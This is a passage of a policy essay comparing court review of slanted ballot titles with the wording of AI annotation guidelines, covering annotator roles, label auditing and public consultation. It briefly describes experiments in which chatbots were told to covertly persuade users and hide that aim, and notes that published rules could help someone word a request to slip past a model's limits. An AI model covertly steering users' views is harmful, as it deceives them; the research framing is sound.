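The following year, after citizens in Missouri forced a referendum on a new map of congressional districts, Hoskins used the same word. His title described the old map as "gerrymandered" and claimed that it "protects incumbent politicians". Democracy Docket's *Missouri court rewrites biased ballot question on GOP gerrymander* reports that Hoskins admitted in court that both phrases were argumentative and likely to create prejudice. In this case the challengers won, and the court replaced his text.

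The difference between the two legal standards probably explains much of the difference in outcomes, though the texts and the judges also differed. A Missouri official can lose by using a loaded word, whereas an Ohio challenger has to show that the word would deceive people. An inventive author can often defend a loaded word by finding a definition that justifies it.

In 2023, Ohio's board replaced "fetus" with "unborn child" in the text for an abortion-rights amendment. The court left that wording in place too, but nearly 57% of voters still approved the amendment. As in Arizona, voters seem to have made up their minds about abortion before they saw the ballot. Redistricting is more obscure, so the board's description of it may have mattered more, though no experiment measured this.

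Idaho's Supreme Court has been stricter about names. In 2023 it told the attorney general, Raúl Labrador, to rewrite his titles for an initiative that supporters called an open primary. State law required the name by which people commonly knew the measure, but he had called it a "nonpartisan blanket primary", a term that few people in Idaho would have recognised. Voters rejected the initiative the next year by more than two to one. In 2025 the court made Labrador replace a short title for an abortion initiative proposed for the 2026 ballot, because he had written "fetus viability" instead of the usual "fetal viability".

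### Would neutral authors solve the problem?

Partisan authorship is the most obvious weakness of these systems, and it isn't confined to one party. California's Democratic attorney general rewrote the title of the 2026 voter identification measure, and a judge allowed it. Missouri's courts also corrected a Democratic secretary of state, Robin Carnahan. In 2008, sponsors wanted to extend the state's ban on human cloning in a way that would limit stem cell research, but she wrote in the title that the measure would repeal the ban. The appeals court wrote a new title, which mentioned the limits on research that voters had approved two years before.

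Having a board write ballot titles doesn't necessarily make them fairer. Colorado and Ohio both have boards, but Ohio's is largely made up of legislators and their leaders' appointees, who vote along party lines. People with less interest in the result would presumably write fairer titles, although whoever appoints them could still favor one side.

Some officials write titles that their opponents can accept. *Stickler v. Ashcroft* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 2017) concerned the summary that Ashcroft, the Republican secretary of state, wrote for a referendum on a law that would have weakened unions. A trial judge had found the summary unfair. Mike Louis, who opposed the law and supported the referendum, joined Ashcroft in defending the summary, and they won on appeal. Neither a lawsuit nor a defeat in the trial court proves that a title is biased.

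David Niven, a political scientist quoted in *Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language* (Hancock, 2026), thinks Missouri's leaders are too far from the average voter to win with straightforward questions. Derek Clinger of the State Democracy Research Initiative, a research group, says officials who write slanted titles often face no punishment beyond having a court reverse them. The official then ends up with roughly the fair title the law already required, while the other side has lost money and months of campaigning. If nobody sues, or the court defers to the official, the slanted title stays.

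This also makes it hard to judge the system by its court cases. We can learn from them how judges treat titles that someone had the money and standing to challenge, but not how many slanted titles went unchallenged or how many officials wrote more carefully because they expected a lawsuit.

### Are the judges writing policy?

Republican officials in Missouri argue that the courts have gone too far. In response to the Fitz-James ruling, Attorney General Catherine Hanaway said there was "no legitimate reason to displace" the text, according to The Pitch's *Missouri appeals court rewrites ballot proposal*. After the court rewrote the title of a tax measure, the governor complained in his office's *Appellate Court Rewrite of Amendment 5 Language* that "three unelected judges" had decided to mislead voters.

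The usual reply is that the legislature told the courts to enforce an impartial standard, and that a court that could only reject a title would leave voters without a lawful one. In 2023, the Missouri Court of Appeals said the trial judge had been entitled to write alternatives to Ashcroft's summaries because they were largely unworkable once it had removed the inaccurate and partisan language. The ACLU of Missouri, which took part in the litigation, quotes this passage.

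That reply justifies a judge's power to write, but the writing still requires judgment. Green and the three appeals judges had the same statute, precedents and agreed facts, but he found "Ensure women's safety" fair and they found it misleading. Someone also had to decide that the repeal should come first, since no statute sets the order of the bullet points. The appeals judges limited their influence by borrowing words from the measure and from earlier rulings, and they published their reasons in an opinion that anyone can check against the text. The legislature gave no comparable explanation for leaving out the repeal.

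Courts that defer avoid much of this difficulty but leave more slanted titles in place. Arizona's judges don't ask whether a title is the best or most reasonable description, so they write less policy themselves but give the secretary of state more room to write it.

### When the ruling comes too late

Courts can work quickly. Arizona's Republican leaders sued over Proposition 145 on 24 July and had a decision by 7 August, which they needed because the printing deadlines for the ballot and the brochure were close. But judges with only two weeks may avoid difficult questions, and little time is left to appeal or to explain the new text to voters. Missouri could settle the abortion summary eleven months before the election only because the legislature had passed the measure so early. Even a timely correction may not reach every ballot, as the printing failure in Fresno County in 2010 shows.

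A court can also cancel a result after the vote, though this is rare. In 2022, Missouri's voters approved an amendment that let the state require Kansas City to spend more on its police. They read on the ballot that governments expected no additional costs, but the city had estimated its cost at nearly 39 million dollars a year. The mayor, Quinton Lucas, sued, and the state's highest court threw out the amendment in *Lucas v. Ashcroft* (2024).

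The court sets a high bar for overturning an election result over a misleading summary. In *McCarty v. Missouri Secretary of State* (2025), business representatives and other voters argued that misleading summaries had tainted the approval of a higher minimum wage and paid sick leave. To overturn the result, they had to show an irregularity serious enough to cast doubt on the fairness of the election. The court let the result stand.

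Missouri voted again on the police amendment in August 2024, this time with the cost on the ballot. The amendment passed again, but support fell from 63% to 51%. The corrected figure, the different electorate of an August primary and news coverage of the lawsuit may all have contributed to the drop.

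## How far does the comparison with ballot titles hold?

Missouri's highest court could throw out the police amendment because voters had read a wrong figure for its cost. No American court has a similar power over annotation guidelines. An argument for giving somebody that power might run like this:

1. Courts are right to correct ballot titles, because an interested party often writes them, most voters never read the measure itself, and a few words can change the result.
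2. Courts can do this fairly, because they can compare a title with the measure it describes.
3. Annotation guidelines resemble ballot titles in all these ways.
4. No other difference between the two is important enough to defeat the comparison.
5. Somebody independent should therefore be able to correct annotation guidelines.

The claims about ballot titles are reasonably secure, although judges disagree about how much slant to tolerate. The claims about annotation guidelines are more doubtful.

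### Interested authors and unseen texts

Companies have an interest in what their guidelines reward. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes a task in which a social media company asked workers whether a post was "building awareness". "Awareness" in effect meant advertising, since a post praising a restaurant's food and karaoke counted but one mainly about the author's life did not. But self-interest is a weaker objection to a company's wording than to an official's, because many of the officials who write ballot titles have a legal duty to be impartial, while a company has no such duty and its customers expect it to design products for its own purposes.

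Voters and annotators also rarely have all the relevant information. Burnett and Kogan's work suggests that voters seldom read the full measure. Annotators do read the guidelines, but they may not know what the labels are for. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and on 24 interviews. In Sofia, the man who briefed annotators on marking damage in photographs of cars did not know why the client wanted this, and the firm's founder thought it had something to do with insurance.

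A voter reads the ballot title, makes the choice and is affected by the result. In AI training, annotators read the guidelines and make the choices, but the result affects users, who usually haven't read the guidelines. Unfair wording can wrong annotators by distorting their judgments, and users by giving them a worse model.

Small changes of wording matter in both cases, but a ballot has a threshold and a model doesn't, so wording seldom has an all-or-nothing effect on a model. If a new ballot title moves support from 49% to 51%, the measure passes instead of failing. In the worked example, the same change in annotators' support for answer A would move a chatbot that started with even odds from giving that answer 49% of the time to 51% at β = 1, or from 46% to 54% at β = 0.25. Moving support from 70% to 72% doesn't change a ballot's result, but the chatbot would still give answer A a little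 more often, so wording can affect a model even when opinion is lopsided.

### A title describes, but a guideline often decides

Missouri's appeals judges could see that the legislature's summary had left out the repeal of abortion rights because they could compare it with the measure itself. Suppose a company tells annotators to prefer "respectful" answers, and later adds that a respectful answer never questions a user's religious beliefs. There may be no other document that defines respect, in which case the company has changed its standard rather than misdescribed it.

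*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general version of this point about "alignment", the usual word for making AI models behave as people want. The paper borrows the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words without a fixed meaning that very different groups can unite behind. Almost everyone can support aligning AI with human values as long as nobody specifies which values. A developer collecting data has to give the word a specific meaning, because somebody must decide what to measure, write the guidelines and hire the annotators.

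Some choices in annotation guidelines look trivial but show how much the author can decide. In one DeepMind project, the guidelines told annotators that "answers which make you read less are better". In an OpenAI project on summarising books, annotators judged overall quality, but the detailed guidelines included a preference for the present tense. Google took its definition of safety for its chatbot LaMDA from its own AI principles. These choices are hard to challenge as inaccurate, though a critic could call any of them unwise.

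An author can't escape this power by leaving the terms undefined. In early work on helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic let its annotators interpret both words as they saw fit. Kirk and colleagues point out that leaving terms open in this way often lets a small and unrepresentative group, such as a few American crowdworkers, decide what the terms mean. They think the group's influence could be more dangerous because it is disguised.

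However, some guidelines can be checked against facts outside them. Kirk and colleagues mention a Polish dictionary of 1745 that defined a horse by saying that everyone can see what a horse is. Similarly, people can tell which of two answers is longer without a guideline, and a company can't make a drug dose safe by defining it as safe. Guidelines can also be checked against a company's public promises. If OpenAI had told contractors in 2025 to reward answers that sold subscriptions, anyone with access to both those instructions and its Model Spec could have seen the conflict.

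Judges don't always find a ready-made standard in a ballot measure. Ohio's Supreme Court had to choose a definition of gerrymandering before it could decide whether the ballot board's text was true. Ballot titles and annotation guidelines differ most over contested words such as "harmful" and "balanced", which are unfortunately the words people most want somebody to police.

### What are the annotators there to do?

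Whether a guideline's wording is unfair also depends on what the company wants from its annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for annotators.

| Role | What annotators contribute | A question that suits the role |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own judgment, applied to cases the designers have no time for | Which answer best fits company policy? |
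| Evidence | Independent information about facts, or about what a community thinks | Would most people find this answer offensive? |
| Authority | A decision that the designers should respect even if they disagree | Should the model be allowed to give this answer? |

A guideline might read "Prefer the answer that spares the user a needless warning". Annotators compare two answers about taking a painkiller with alcohol, only one of which includes a warning. The word "needless" suggests that the warning should go. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators would choose the answer with the warning if the question were neutral, but only 40 choose it under this guideline.

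If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgment, the hint is legitimate. The company has decided that its chatbot warns people too often, and it uses the word "needless" to tell annotators so. The 40 who still choose the warning have misunderstood or ignored the instruction, and a blunter sentence would have worked better. The wording has not distorted the company's decision, even if the decision is a bad one.

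If annotators are meant to show what people want, the same word makes the measurement invalid. The company wanted to find out that, say, 60% of people prefer the warning, but it recorded the effect of its own hint instead.

The damage can be worse when the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether the combination is dangerous enough to need a warning. Coyne refers to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority verdict becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 annotators who each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a leading word cuts each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more annotators makes the result worse.

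Finally, suppose the company has promised to let a representative group decide how often its chatbot should warn people. If the company's wording of the guidelines turns a 60 to 40 majority for the warning into a 60 to 40 majority against it, the company has tilted a vote it had promised to respect. That is very close to what an official does by writing a slanted ballot title.

Coyne doesn't apply the three roles to leading wording in this way, but the result follows from them and limits the comparison with ballots. Coyne finds that InstructGPT's contractors were mostly extending the judgment of OpenAI's researchers, whereas nobody asks voters to extend the attorney general's. Coyne thinks annotators would have to be a random or representative group to have anything like voters' authority, and the company would probably have to agree to be bound by their choices. Contractors whom a company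 selects for agreeing with its staff are not such a group.

Many guidelines leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI's overall instructions for InstructGPT didn't specify whether contractors should judge answers by company policy, their own opinions or the public's. Some may have tried to guess what OpenAI wanted, while others gave their own opinions. Anthropic appeared to want annotators' independent judgment in its early project, but its researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat channel.

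Coyne uses "misattribution" for cases in which a company's public account of its annotation doesn't match how the annotation works. For example, a company might claim to trust independent experts while steering their answers. The experts would then appear to share responsibility for a harmful model, although the company had kept control. An outsider could detect this by comparing the company's account with the wording its annotators received, without needing a neutral definition of "harmful". For this kind of fault, at least, a guideline can be as easy to check as a ballot title.

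### Can annotators refuse?

Voters who distrust a ballot title can vote no in secret without penalty, but annotators who disagree with their instructions can lose pay. Miceli and Posada studied three online work platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina, using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews. Some of the documents warned that people who gave poor answers would be "banned and not paid". In practice, an answer was accurate if it matched the client's view. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker, explained that clients might not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If he disagreed, he said, they would mark his work as wrong. Workers on the platforms could not send feedback to clients.

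Habit may matter more than threats. In Sofia, Miceli and colleagues observed a project in which annotators sorted faces by sex, age band and seven ethnic categories, including "Caucasian" and "Afroamerican". The researchers thought many of these judgments were far from obvious, but the annotator who managed the project told them, "Everything is clear!" In Buenos Aires, a prospective client let a team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. Even then, the team's quality analyst described trying to guess what the client would value most. Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients' power is most effective when annotators accept the categories as natural and don't notice that anyone chose them.

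These findings come from a few workplaces, and much of the work was image labelling done before ChatGPT existed. The researchers didn't measure how often annotators privately disagreed with an instruction. They also don't accuse clients of bad intentions, and some of the people they met found work easier with clear rules. But the studies give reason to doubt that annotators are a strong check on whoever writes the guidelines, because refusing an instruction is a serious step for someone who earns 1.70 dollars an hour, as annotators did in Buenos Aires in 2019.

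Guidelines are more powerful than ballot titles in one respect, because most annotators will follow wording they dislike. But this also means that the usual complaint about ballot titles, that they deceive people, often doesn't apply to guidelines. An annotator who reads "banned and not paid" knows exactly who is in charge. Impartial wording would do little to change that, but better pay or a right to object might.

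### A text that keeps changing

A ballot measure usually gets one vote, and a law that passes under a misleading title can last for decades, but companies frequently rewrite their guidelines. Miceli and Posada describe instructions for labelling street scenes that at first classed people sitting on the ground or on a bench as "pedestrian". Whoever wrote them apparently hadn't considered that some people sleep in the street, and an update then created a separate label that covered people lying down.

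Frequent revision weakens the case for outside review, because a company can correct a bad rule within days, without a lawsuit. It also makes review harder. The Fitz-James case took 154 days to reach Missouri's appeals judges. At the rate Apple's contractor reported, its guidelines would have gone through about 30 updates in that time, and a disputed sentence might have disappeared before anyone ruled on it, though its influence on the model could remain.

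### Whose product is it?

The main opposing view is that a chatbot belongs to the company that made it. A ballot title is the state's description of a proposed law, and citizens can't ask for a different ballot. But users who dislike Grok's politics can switch to Claude or download an open model. On this view, a company that writes foolish guidelines will lose customers, and nobody else needs to correct the guidelines.

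Coyne gives part of this argument some weight. Developers have a stake in their reputation, and perhaps a free-speech interest in how their models talk. The public has no obvious right to decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Leaving the decision with developers may also have an advantage, because everyone then knows whom to blame for the result. If a public body had approved the wording, a company whose model caused harm could point to the approval. Government review would also bring its own dangers, as China's rules on political content suggest.

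Market choice works best for qualities that users can see. People quickly notice if a chatbot is long-winded or preachy. They are less likely to notice a consistent slant in its answers about taxes, because few people put the same question to several models. Some important differences, such as how persuasive each model is, are almost impossible for customers to notice in ordinary use. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on a total of 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

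Other people have no choice of model. An employer picks the assistant its staff must use, and a job applicant has no say in which model reads the application. Switching may also change less than it seems to. For example, a user who objects to OpenAI's approach to political questions gains little by moving to Anthropic, whose instructions are similar. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) makes the related point that models can offer varied answers while the people affected still have no authority over the categories behind those answers.

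Users can protect themselves better if they know what a chatbot has been told to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that argued for a British policy. One group first read its actual instructions, including the order to hide its aim. Disclosing the intention to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. Instructions for a single conversation are much easier to interpret than 170 pages of guidelines, but the experiment suggests that having a choice helps users more when they are informed.

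A company's property rights give it a stronger claim to decide some questions than others. Coyne would leave matters of style largely to the developer, but would seek binding public input on political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer. Although there is a correct answer about who won, whether a widely used model should refuse to give it is a separate decision that affects public debate.

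Under public control, a majority can impose its values on everyone else, just as a company can. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare control by the people affected with control by experts and doubt that either is enough. They favour a mixture of the two, with safeguards against monopoly. Those safeguards also matter to defenders of the market, since the freedom to switch does little for users if there is only one good model.

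The comparison with ballot titles is strongest when a company claims that its annotators speak for the public, or when its guidelines cover contested political subjects and users have few alternatives. It gives almost no reason to have an outsider rewrite a rule about tone.

### How much is at stake?

A slanted ballot title matters because it can change the law. A slanted guideline might influence politics by changing what users believe, and AI models can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters across experiments with almost 7,000 people. But the models in those experiments were trying to change people's minds, whereas a chatbot trained under slanted guidelines would more often be helping with ordinary tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet.

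*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

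Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

Even the 1-point figure may overstate what a slanted guideline could do to public opinion on one issue over the same period. The covert chatbot was instructed to argue against whatever each participant already believed, whereas a model trained on slanted labels might only choose slightly different facts and adjectives. The slanted model would also push everyone in the same direction, and many users would already agree with it. If a country is evenly divided and 1% of the opponents change sides, support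 rises by half a point, which would not have reversed even Pennsylvania's 51% to 49% vote on the retirement age for judges.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Models instructed to argue for a side persuaded people, but the researchers detected no effect from the models' own leanings without such instructions. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli looked for signs of strong AI persuasion outside the laboratory and found none.

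There is some evidence on the other side. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people talked to a chatbot while deciding whether to change American defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the issue around particular values made significantly different choices from those whose chatbot was neutral. This result may apply when people consult a chatbot about a decision they are about to make, such as how to vote on an unfamiliar ballot measure. The effect of a slant could also build up over several years and across hundreds of subjects, and an eight-week experiment on one policy cannot rule that out.

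Guidelines affect more than persuasion. Meta's standards mattered because of what a chatbot might say to a child. Google's rules on fact-checking mattered because a patient who follows bad advice about a dose can be harmed even if their opinions don't change.

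## How could annotation guidelines be published, tested and reviewed?

Meta removed the passages about children from its standards after Reuters obtained a copy and asked about them. No court had ordered this, and Reuters didn't have to prove that the passages had changed a chatbot's answers. But a review that depends on a leak will miss most guidelines. Companies could instead publish their guidelines routinely, test the wording before using it, let outsiders audit the labels, consult the public, or give somebody a right to object. Researchers and companies have tried some of these measures on a small scale, and in the two largest public consultations the company kept the power to make the final decision.

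### What would a company have to publish?

The specifications that companies already publish leave out much of what an annotator needs. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the behaviour the company wants, but not the training methods or every internal policy distinction. It is also usually written for up to three months ahead, so a model may differ from the text only because training has yet to catch up. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises Anthropic's constitution for explaining little about how the company uses it in training, and for giving only a few broad examples of the more specific guidelines that Claude should also follow.

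A fuller record would include the instructions that contractors and AI raters receive, along with their history.

| What the company would publish | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every version, with dates | Which rules changed, and when |
| Worked examples and answers to annotators' questions | Whether the exceptions undo the general rule |
| Pictures of the annotation screen | Whether layout or order might affect labels |
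| The reason for each change, and who proposed and approved it | Whether, say, government relations staff had a say in a political rule |
| For AI raters, the model, its version and the full prompt | Whether verdicts could have changed while the rules stayed the same |

Companies could start from the guidelines they already have. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says that the first Model Spec drew partly on documents the company already used internally.

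### Have documentation schemes worked?

Researchers have tried to make this kind of record routine. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining why it was made, what it contains and how the data was collected. The idea comes from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

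*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) asks developers to record the precise instructions annotators received, how the developers chose the wording, and how they checked that it was clear. In its hypothetical example, a developer who wants annotators to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity tries slightly different instructions in several small pilots and keeps the wording that annotators find least confusing.

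The same imaginary developer rejects annotators who don't label certain tweets as toxic, because the research team considers those tweets unambiguous. Someone with a different idea of toxicity might object to this rule, but only if the developer has written it down.

Many researchers still don't publish their annotation guidelines. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers explained annotator recruitment for 90% of the tasks but released the guidelines for only 34%. The 34% figure is approximate, because experts who checked a sample of the papers by hand often disagreed about whether guidelines were available. It may also be too high for the field as a whole, since the study searched for papers that mentioned annotation prominently.

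In 2022, the main conferences in the field introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation. Reporting was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. They also found that papers reported less when annotators had judged a model's output than when they had built a dataset. This is discouraging because annotators for RLHF judge model output.

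*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors often fill in dataset documentation forms vaguely, reviewers lack the time or guidance to assess them, and people who use the datasets seldom consult them. Of the four earlier schemes it compares, including the original datasheets, only one covers annotators' guidelines. The paper proposes that people or AI models score each dataset against a detailed rubric. This should make missing guidelines easier to spot, but a developer could presumably still score well with clear, detailed guidelines that were highly partisan.

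Conferences can refuse papers that don't include the guidelines, but this doesn't affect a company that publishes no paper. A large customer can put pressure on such a company, and the American government, for example, could add annotation guidelines to the documents it requests from vendors.

### Trade secrets and loopholes

Companies have reasons to keep guidelines private. A developer may have spent months learning which instructions produce useful labels, and a competitor could copy published guidelines for free. Users could also learn from them where a model's limits are. Anyone who read Google's rule on slurs would know that they could make the model repeat a slur by typing it first, and a detailed rule about chemical weapons could help someone word a dangerous request so that the model would not detect it.

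These objections are much stronger for some rules than for others. A competitor gains little from learning which sources a company considers reliable on immigration, and a user can do little harm by knowing that a chatbot should present both sides of a tax debate. A company could therefore publish its rules on politics and on its own commercial interests, and show the riskier passages only to an auditor.

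The auditor would need to know that the company hadn't edited the private passages before handing them over. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of each version of the guidelines on the day it takes effect. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different code, and it is practically impossible to write a second document with the same one. The auditor can later recalculate the code and check that it matches, while the public learns nothing about the text.

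However, a hash doesn't prove that annotators used the document. A company could publish a bland text and give its real instructions in a chat room. InstructGPT's researchers gave instructions on edge cases this way, though not to hide them. An auditor would have to compare the official text with the instructions contractors received, and the contractors may be the only people who can supply those.

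### Testing two drafts

Before publishing its guidelines, a company can test whether their wording affects annotators' judgments. In a split-sample experiment, two groups of its own annotators judge the same pairs of answers using different drafts.

Suppose each pair contains a hedged answer and a direct one, and annotators using the first draft choose the hedged answer 50% of the time. The company wants to know whether the second draft raises this to 55%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. If p1 and p2 are the two shares, the number of labels it needs for each draft is roughly

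n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)] / (p1 - p2)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With shares of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 labels per draft. Because the difference is squared, detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many labels.

This assumes that every label is independent, as if each came from a different person. But an annotator who dislikes hedging will dislike it in pair after pair, so the company learns less from fifty labels by one person than from one label by each of fifty people. If each annotator supplies m labels, and the correlation between two labels from the same person is ρ (rho), the company must multiply n by 1 + (m - 1)ρ. With 50 labels each and a correlation of 0.05, it needs 3.45 times as many labels.

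| Shift to detect | Independent labels per draft | Labels per draft at 50 per annotator | Annotators per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 1,330 | 27 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 5,390 | 108 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 33,800 | 676 |

Asking the same people for more labels soon stops helping. At this correlation, a company with fewer than about 80 annotators per draft couldn't reliably detect the five-point shift, however many labels each supplied. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If it had split them into two groups of 20, the smallest shift it could have reliably detected would have been about ten points.

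A large developer should be able to afford to test two drafts. At 5,390 labels each, they would need 10,780 labels in total, and the developer can still train on the labels from the draft it keeps. But if 1% of its ordinary comparisons concern politics, only about 54 of the 5,390 labels would test a political rule, so it would need a separate set of political comparisons.

The experiment could also answer the question that Kern and colleagues' study of screen layouts left open. The company would add a third group of annotators, who also use the first draft, and train a reward model on each group's labels. Differences between the two first-draft groups would show how much labels and models vary just because different people did the labeling. If the model trained on the second-draft group's labels differed from the other two by much more than that, the wording would be the likely cause.

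When two drafts produce different labels, the company still has to work out which draft is better. If annotators are supposed to apply company policy, the policy's author can label a sample, and the company can keep the draft whose labels match the author's most often. If annotators are supposed to give their own opinions, there are no correct labels to compare against. A large gap between drafts then means the company is partly measuring the effect of its own wording, and it should look for a plainer question. Pilots like those in Díaz and colleagues' example might not reveal this effect, because wording can be clear and still favour one side, as with the UK's tests of referendum questions.

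An author who wants to slant the labels can use the same experiment to find the wording that slants them most. A company could just as easily run several tests and publish only the one with a reassuring result. For outsiders to trust its tests, it would have to announce in advance which drafts it would compare and what it would count as a difference, then publish every result.

No company could test 70 updates a year in this way, and most updates don't warrant it. Testing makes most sense for changes that affect contested subjects or a large share of the labels. AI raters can compare drafts of any size cheaply, but they are a poor substitute for human testers if people will do the labelling. When researchers reversed medical criteria, some AI raters kept their verdicts. Tests with those raters would have made almost any edit look harmless.

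Only the developer can easily run such a trial, because it controls the annotators and the training. A government or business customer could require the results before buying the model.

### Working out the rules from the labels

An auditor with access to preference data can start from the labels and ask what rules they seem to follow. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted preference data by the human values it contained. They drew seven groups of values from works of philosophy and ethics, and five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from a dataset that Anthropic had published. The team then trained a small model on those labels and used it to classify the rest of that dataset and two others.

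In the hand-labelled sample, 37% of the examples were about seeking information for practical use and 31% were about gaining knowledge. Only 3% concerned justice and the rights of people or animals. Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on so few examples about rights would handle the subject badly. This is plausible, but they didn't train a chatbot to test it.

These shares mostly describe what people asked about and show little about which answers the annotators rewarded. When the researchers classified the preferred and rejected answers separately, the results were almost identical. Knowledge made up 33.8% of the preferred examples and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and rights made up 1.8% of both. Similar results are to be expected because both answers in a pair follow the same question. The small model also processed only a limited stretch of each conversation, so in long ones it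 may have stopped before the two answers diverged.

The audit was better at finding individual mistakes. In one example, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the model suggested changing the definition of a woman, and the dataset listed this as the better answer. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the guidelines alone.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Anthropic's method by starting with preferences and looking for principles that would explain them. The researchers show an AI model a pair of answers and the one that a person chose, and have it propose principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They repeat this for many pairs, group similar principles and keep one from each group. The model then applies each principle to the data, and the researchers keep those that agree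 with people's choices more often than they conflict with them. Finally, an AI model tries to reproduce the choices using only the finished list.

The method recovered useful rules even when the researchers reversed people's choices, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. Without any principles, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices because it still chose good answers. With a list of principles inferred from 65 examples, it matched 66% of choices it hadn't been shown. An auditor could therefore discover an unusual, undisclosed rule if it affected enough of the labels.

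Findeis and colleagues also used their method to look for biases in public datasets. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers matched 57% of the choices to which it applied. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. If one company had collected both datasets, an auditor would want to know whether its instructions on neutrality had changed in between. But the two projects had different participants and kinds of question, either of which could explain the gap.

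The researchers caution that a principle can match people's choices without having caused them. Annotators who choose long answers may be following a rule about length, a rule about completeness, or no rule. Several lists of principles may also fit the same data equally well. An auditor with the company's guidelines could at least check whether they contained a rule like the one in the list.

The results also depend on the auditor's methods. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same inferred principles in two ways. In one, an AI model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, the model compared the answers under each principle separately, and the answer favoured by most principles won. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When two models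 applied the same principle and both rated it relevant, they also agreed 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model applied it twice.

Principles applied by an AI model reproduced about 65% of people's choices in that study. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, though on different data, so 65% is a better result than it seems. When the researchers rewrote weak principles using examples where those principles had failed, the two ways of applying the list agreed more often (78% of the time), but the list's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles is incomplete without the method for settling conflicts between them. The same must be true of published guidelines, which is a good reason to publish an AI rater's model and prompt along with its rules.

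This kind of audit could miss a political rule that applies to only a few comparisons. By default, inverse constitutional AI discards principles that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons, to avoid overly specific ones. If 1% of a company's data concerned politics, the method would discard even a rule that decided every political comparison. To find such a rule, an auditor would have to analyse the political comparisons separately, and so would need to know roughly what to look for.

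Both methods also need the data, and the studies used public datasets because companies rarely share their own. A regulator with inspection powers or a customer with enough money at stake could demand access. Illinois could add annotation to the safety audits it will require from 2028, though a company would probably challenge an audit of its political rules in court.

### Asking the public

An audit can show whether labels follow a rule, but not whether the rule is good. Companies have experimented with asking the public to judge the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The voting software identified two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept the statements that had enough support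 in both.

The resulting constitution overlapped with the company's own by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. A statement that AI should not be trained on diversity, equity and inclusion was left out for lack of support. A statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty first were left out because the groups disagreed about them.

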